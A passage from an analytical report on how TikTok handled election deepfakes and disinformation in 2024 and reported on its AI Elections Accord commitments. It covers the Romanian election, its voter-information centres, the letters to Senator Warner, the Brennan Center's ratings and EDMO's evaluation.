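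One version carried a link to TikTok's election information page. Software may have added the link without anybody looking at the clip, because TikTok routinely put such links on election-related videos and this one had hashtags naming both states. Wegner concluded from the link that TikTok must have reviewed the clip and failed to enforce its labelling rule, but the link doesn't necessarily show this.

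Reasonable people could disagree about whether TikTok should have removed the videos. They mocked Lang for her party's prospects, one of them to comic music, and the accord asks platforms to protect satire. But TikTok's own rules banned misleading fakes that degrade a public figure. The missing label is much harder to defend, because the clips looked realistic, TikTok's policy required disclosure, and fact-checkers had pointed them out.

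The three copies of one clip show that reporting a deepfake to TikTok could have no effect for weeks, even when professionals reported it. They are too few to estimate how many deepfakes TikTok missed, and Wegner acknowledged that the findings weren't representative.

### Romania's annulled election

TikTok's biggest election controversy of 2024 was over Romania's presidential election and had little to do with deepfakes. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, an independent who had campaigned heavily on TikTok, unexpectedly won the first round. Suspicions quickly arose that a covert online campaign had helped him. On 6 December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the entire election.

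The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 17 December. It is investigating how TikTok handled the risks from political ads and paid political content, and from its recommendation system, which networks of fake accounts can try to manipulate. The accord covers deceptive AI content, so it has almost no bearing on either issue. For example, it doesn't cover manipulation by thousands of fake accounts that post the same comment praising a candidate.

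TikTok said it was cooperating fully and defended its preparations as thorough. It had barred every presidential candidate's account from buying ads and removed 2,743 political ads in the four weeks before the vote. It had 99 Romanian-speaking moderators, which it said was the largest such team of any platform in the country. It had asked the Romanian authorities for a list of candidates before the election, and later encouraged them to share any intelligence they had.

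But TikTok's own figures show two weak points. The first is timing. In November, TikTok removed a network of 78 fake accounts that promoted Georgescu. Another network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, posted comments promoting him and the AUR party. TikTok listed that network's removal under December, after the first round.

The second is hidden payment, since a ban on political ads doesn't achieve much if campaigns can quietly pay influencers instead. TikTok prohibited this too, but said it removed such content in response to evidence-based requests or credible information from regulators. The EU disinformation code also calls for platforms to provide data on influencers' undisclosed paid promotion. TikTok gave none for the second half of 2024, citing "insufficient data".

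Some accounts in one of the Romanian networks posted an AI-generated video of Stephen the Great, who ruled Moldavia in the fifteenth century. The network had 68 accounts, run from Moldova, that promoted a politician and the Social Democratic Party. The video would probably still fall outside the accord, because Stephen was not a candidate.

The Commission's case was still open in January 2026, more than a year after it began.

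## How did TikTok inform voters and account for its promises?

Companies that signed the accord also agreed to educate the public about election deepfakes and to explain how they were dealing with them. TikTok did a fair amount of both in 2024, and it answered all three requests for a progress report. But its evidence about voters consists almost entirely of view counts, and the main assessment of its promises relied on TikTok's own statements without verifying them.

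### What voters saw in the app

TikTok prompted users to open one of its election centres when they watched or searched for election content. For example, someone who searched for how to register to vote could go straight to the relevant page without leaving TikTok.

The US centre, made with Democracy Works, covered all 50 states and Washington, DC. Loftus (2024) announced its expansion on 4 September in *Continuing to protect the integrity of TikTok through the US elections*. TikTok added detailed answers to common questions about voting and promised details of what was on the ballot, followed by live results from the Associated Press in November.

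TikTok (2024) told Senator Mark Warner that it built its centres elsewhere with election authorities and fact-checking organisations. For the European elections, it planned 27 local-language centres, one for each EU country. Syed (2024) reported this plan in *How TikTok Is Fighting Fake News Ahead Of The Elections* two days before TikTok signed the accord, so the centres weren't a result of the accord.

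The US centre had received more than 7 million views by 4 September 2024. By 16 January 2025 the total was over 60 million, according to TikTok's letter to the Brennan Center. In the EU, people visited the centres more than 7.5 million times in the month before they voted, Social Media Today reported. The Irish centre accounted for more than 104,000 of TikTok's European visits, according to RTÉ.

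### Why 60 million views is hard to interpret

About 53 million of the US views came after 4 September. A big increase is expected close to an election, when people look up where and how to vote. But TikTok had also added the election results to the centre, so the count may include people who opened it on election night to see who was winning. Only views from before the polls closed could have helped anyone vote, and TikTok didn't say how many there were.

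Sixty million views is roughly one for every three of TikTok's 170 million US users, but some people probably opened the page several times, which would mean fewer than 60 million people saw it.

Comparing platforms doesn't help much, because TikTok's 7.5 million figure counts visits to a separate page, while Meta's figures count interactions with notices. Meta reported that users engaged with its European election notices more than 41 million times on Facebook and 58 million times on Instagram, according to Ó Fathaigh (2024), in *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation detailing platform measures*.

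### The literacy videos

TikTok also made videos about misinformation and AI. It told Warner that experts recommend AI labels but warn that the labels can confuse viewers who don't know what they mean. It therefore planned 12 videos for 2024 with MediaWise, a media literacy programme run by the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. The videos would teach general skills for judging information and explain tools like the AI label. A separate series, made with guidance from WITNESS, would cover AI labelling and misleading AI content.

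By May 2024, TikTok had also launched media literacy campaigns in 18 European countries and scheduled nine more. It provided videos and other material for an AI awareness campaign in Mexico and planned to add Spanish-language videos from the fact-checking group Factchequeado to the US election centre.

In January 2025, TikTok said that its new media literacy videos had drawn over 80 million views. It didn't say how many videos this covered, where people had watched them, whether all 12 MediaWise videos had been released, or how long someone had to watch for a view to count. Because people swipe through TikTok videos quickly, many of those views may have lasted only a second or two.

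Awareness campaigns can reach far more people than they engage. In the AI Elections Accord update, Microsoft said that its campaigns outside the US had reached more than 350 million people and led to almost three million engagements, which is less than one engagement for every hundred people reached. TikTok gave no figure that would allow the same calculation.

Even a high engagement rate wouldn't show that users learned anything. TikTok could test this by showing the videos to a random half of a group of users, then asking the whole group to tell real clips from AI ones. If those who had seen the videos did better, the videos probably helped. TikTok controls who sees what, so it could do this fairly easily, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

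The share-cancel rate in TikTok's European reports comes closest to evidence about behaviour. It measures how often people decide not to share a video after seeing a warning label on it. But some would have changed their minds anyway, so measuring the label's effect requires a comparison group that didn't see it. The rate also covers only warnings on individual videos, so it can't show whether the literacy campaigns worked.

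### What TikTok told Senator Warner

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent TikTok nine questions on 14 May 2024. TikTok replied ten days later with its most detailed account of the year. In its more specific answers, TikTok explained where in the app to report deepfakes, said that more than 250 organisations could report content through a special channel, and listed the campaigns described above.

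Other answers avoided the question:

- Warner asked for the engagement rate of TikTok's public education work. TikTok described the work but gave no rate.
- He asked whether TikTok would commit to a common database of content that breaks the rules. TikTok said it "welcomes the opportunity to join additional initiatives", which is neither a yes nor a no.
- He asked what kinds of AI detectors TikTok was developing and how far they depended on help from AI companies. TikTok said it "continues to develop and test models" and was working with others on metadata. It didn't describe the detectors or say how well they worked.

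Asking for the engagement rate was reasonable, although some campaigns had barely started. TikTok could have given a rate for the finished campaigns or promised to send the figures later. It didn't provide them at either of its two later opportunities that year and the next.

### What the later accounts added

TikTok's entry in the accord's September update was much shorter than its May letter and mostly repeated it, including the figure of 37 million creators who had used the labelling tool. The tool had gained those users in about eight months, so more people very likely tried it over the summer, and TikTok had probably copied the old number.

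Some steps in the update were new. TikTok had tightened its rules on misleading AI content and was working with other companies on an AI literacy initiative from the National Association for Media Literacy Education, a US nonprofit. It had also set up a US Elections Integrity Advisory Group and a US Election Integrity Hub.

The advisory group consisted of outside experts on subjects such as civic integrity, violent extremism and voter protection. TikTok's accord entry listed AI among their specialities, but its September announcement didn't. TikTok said it consulted the group regularly, but it didn't name the members in either document or give an example of advice it had followed. The group probably wasn't responsible for the stricter AI rules, which took effect in May, well before TikTok announced the group.

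The hub was a web page where TikTok promised continuous updates on its US election work, including the misinformation it was acting against and how it was using the experts' feedback. This went beyond the accord, which didn't require regular reporting. In a January 2025 letter to the Brennan Center, TikTok said it would keep sharing information on the hub about removals of AI content that broke its rules. But TikTok didn't give the number of removals in the letter, even though the letter was supposed to explain how it had kept its promises on AI.

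The January letter dropped the 37 million figure and added the view counts for the election centre and the videos. It also included the 97% proactive removal rate, which wasn't specific to AI.

In its standard request, the Brennan Center asked companies to address each numbered commitment. TikTok sent a general letter instead, which made gaps harder to spot. TikTok did not say in any of its three accounts how many election deepfakes it had removed, or whether it had tested its own AI effects to see if people could use them to fake a candidate.

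### Cooperation with other companies

Most of TikTok's evidence of cooperation came from the May letter. TikTok had joined the Content Authenticity Initiative and supported a framework for responsible AI media from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers. The Partnership had published a case study about TikTok's labelling policy. TikTok also worked with StopNCII.org, which helps people stop others from sharing their intimate images without consent.

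StopNCII shows how companies could share signals, though it has nothing to do with elections. When someone reports an image, the service sends a hash of it to TikTok and other companies, which can then find and remove copies without exchanging the image itself.

TikTok told Warner that it continuously searched for reposts of AI content it had removed, so it had at least some of the technology for a similar system covering election deepfakes. But it didn't commit to pooling that information with its rivals.

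There is a reasonable case against having every platform automatically delete whatever is in the database. A news programme might show a political deepfake to debunk it, whereas an intimate image shared without consent is harmful almost wherever it appears. Automatic deletion would also spread one company's mistake to every platform. But platforms could send matches to a human moderator instead, so these risks don't explain why TikTok avoided Warner's question.

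Some other signatories reported more concrete joint work on elections than TikTok did. Microsoft worked with Truepic on an app to help campaigns and news organisations prove that their media was authentic, and it funded AI education together with OpenAI. The closest thing TikTok reported was the literacy initiative.

### How the Brennan Center scored TikTok

In February 2025, the Brennan Center assessed how all 27 signatories had followed through, using the same three rounds of reporting. It rated each company's answers on each commitment, then kept the best of the three ratings as the overall score. These are the ratings for TikTok in the Brennan Center grid:

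| Commitment | May 2024 | September 2024 | January 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Assess AI models | Partially met | Not met | Not met | Partially met |
| 3. Detect deceptive content | Met | Partially met | Met | Met |
| 4. Respond to it | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. Cooperate with other companies | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 6. Inform the public | Met | Met | Met | Met |
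| 7. Engage with experts | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |
| 8. Support public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The Brennan Center rated TikTok "met" overall on six commitments and "partially met" on two. On cooperation, for example, the overall rating is the "met" that TikTok earned in May for the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Partnership on AI and StopNCII. The Brennan Center kept that rating even though it found nothing relevant in the two later accounts and marked both "not met".

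A "not met" rating can simply mean that a company failed to mention something, so TikTok hadn't necessarily stopped cooperating between May and September. If the Brennan Center had used the most recent rating instead of the best one, TikTok would have ended up with five "met", one "partially met" and two "not met".

Keeping a company's best rating fairly avoids penalizing it for not repeating itself. But a company that sent an excellent letter in May could abandon all the work in June and still keep its score.

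The Brennan Center acknowledged the bigger limitation, that it accepted the companies' claims without checking them. It labelled its top rating "commitment met per self-report". TikTok got that rating for responding to deceptive content because it had described suitable rules and procedures. TikTok would have got the same rating whether it enforced those rules perfectly or left deepfakes online for weeks, as it did with the three copies of the Ricarda Lang video in Germany.

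Some individual ratings also look wrong, with some too high and others too low. TikTok received "partially met" for assessing its AI models because it said it was developing and testing models to help detect AI content. Those are detectors, not tools for making deepfakes, so "not met" would have been more accurate.

The Brennan Center found it "unclear" whether TikTok's election advisers were internal or external, although TikTok had said the group was meant to provide insights from outside the company. In the last round, the Center rated the chip designer Arm "partially met" on cooperation for continuing to work with C2PA, but rated TikTok "not met" even though its letter described using C2PA's standard.

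The ratings are still a useful measure of reporting, and TikTok did well by that standard. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half took part in each of the later rounds. TikTok was one of only six to respond in all three rounds.

### Reporting under the EU code

TikTok had to provide much more detail in Europe. Ó Fathaigh noted that the EU disinformation code contains 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms report on it every six months. TikTok's September 2024 report described fact-checking in at least one official language of every EU country and a "Mission Control Centre" for election problems.

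The code is still voluntary, and companies can opt out of parts of it. For example, TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) states that the company did not sign up to a measure on keeping advertising away from disinformation.

Outsiders have examined these reports more closely than the Brennan Center could examine the accord letters. Botan and Meyer (2025) led an evaluation, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers, fact-checkers and media literacy specialists. The evaluation covered eight of the code's commitments and the first half of 2024, which included the European elections. Two reviewers read the reports for each service and compared the claims with outside sources where they could. EDMO also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about how useful the platforms' work was in practice.

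TikTok's reporting compared well with that of Google, Meta and Microsoft. The reviewers found that TikTok documented a broader range of national literacy campaigns, but complained about the lack of detail by country and patchy engagement data. EDMO rates TikTok's compliance on media literacy as "high" in its summary but "partial" in the chapter on the subject. The lower rating fits the written criticism better.

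The experts were less impressed, rating TikTok's efforts "fair" for users, "poor" for researchers and "very poor" for fact-checkers. These ratings rest on very few cases, because the respondents reported only ten tools, activities or partnerships involving TikTok, compared with 37 for Facebook. They mentioned TikTok's media literacy activities only three times, twice in reference to its video campaign for the European elections. That's too few to judge the campaigns, but it suggests that many people working in this field hadn't come across them.

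TikTok got a "high" compliance rating for giving researchers access to data, the best of the four companies, partly because it published clear documentation and figures on applications from each country. But a researcher who had used TikTok's data tool rated it "not useful", saying the data was of poor quality and didn't match what researchers had collected directly from the site. One complaint doesn't prove that the tool was bad, but readers couldn't have learned about the problem from TikTok's documentation.

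EDMO's evaluation is better evidence than the Brennan Center's ratings because it combines checks of the reports with the experience of people outside the company. But it covers disinformation in general and doesn't separately assess how TikTok handled election deepfakes.

### The first audit under the code

Since 1 July 2025, signatories' compliance with the code has also been subject to independent annual audits, according to the European Commission. The accord never had a similar requirement.

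The audits build on an existing system under the Digital Services Act. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reported that 19 of the 21 platforms with published results got a negative overall opinion in the 2025 round. By elimination, TikTok was one of the 19. Only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations across all the platforms were negative, so the overall result sounds worse than it is.

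That round of audits didn't cover the disinformation code. Auditors were due to add it for the 2025–2026 period, with the first results expected in 2026. Five platforms included a similar code on hate speech in their 2025 audits, but TikTok had not yet done so.

Some of the 2026 risk reports were still missing on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). TikTok had published its risk assessment, which gave another large label count of 75.7 million videos between April 2025 and March 2026. Scott and Jahangir pointed out that it was unclear whether this was all of the AI content on the platform. No result for TikTok under the disinformation code seems to have attracted coverage so far.

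An audit could check whether TikTok's reports are accurate. But it will cover the company's work in 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how well TikTok kept its promises during the 2024 elections.
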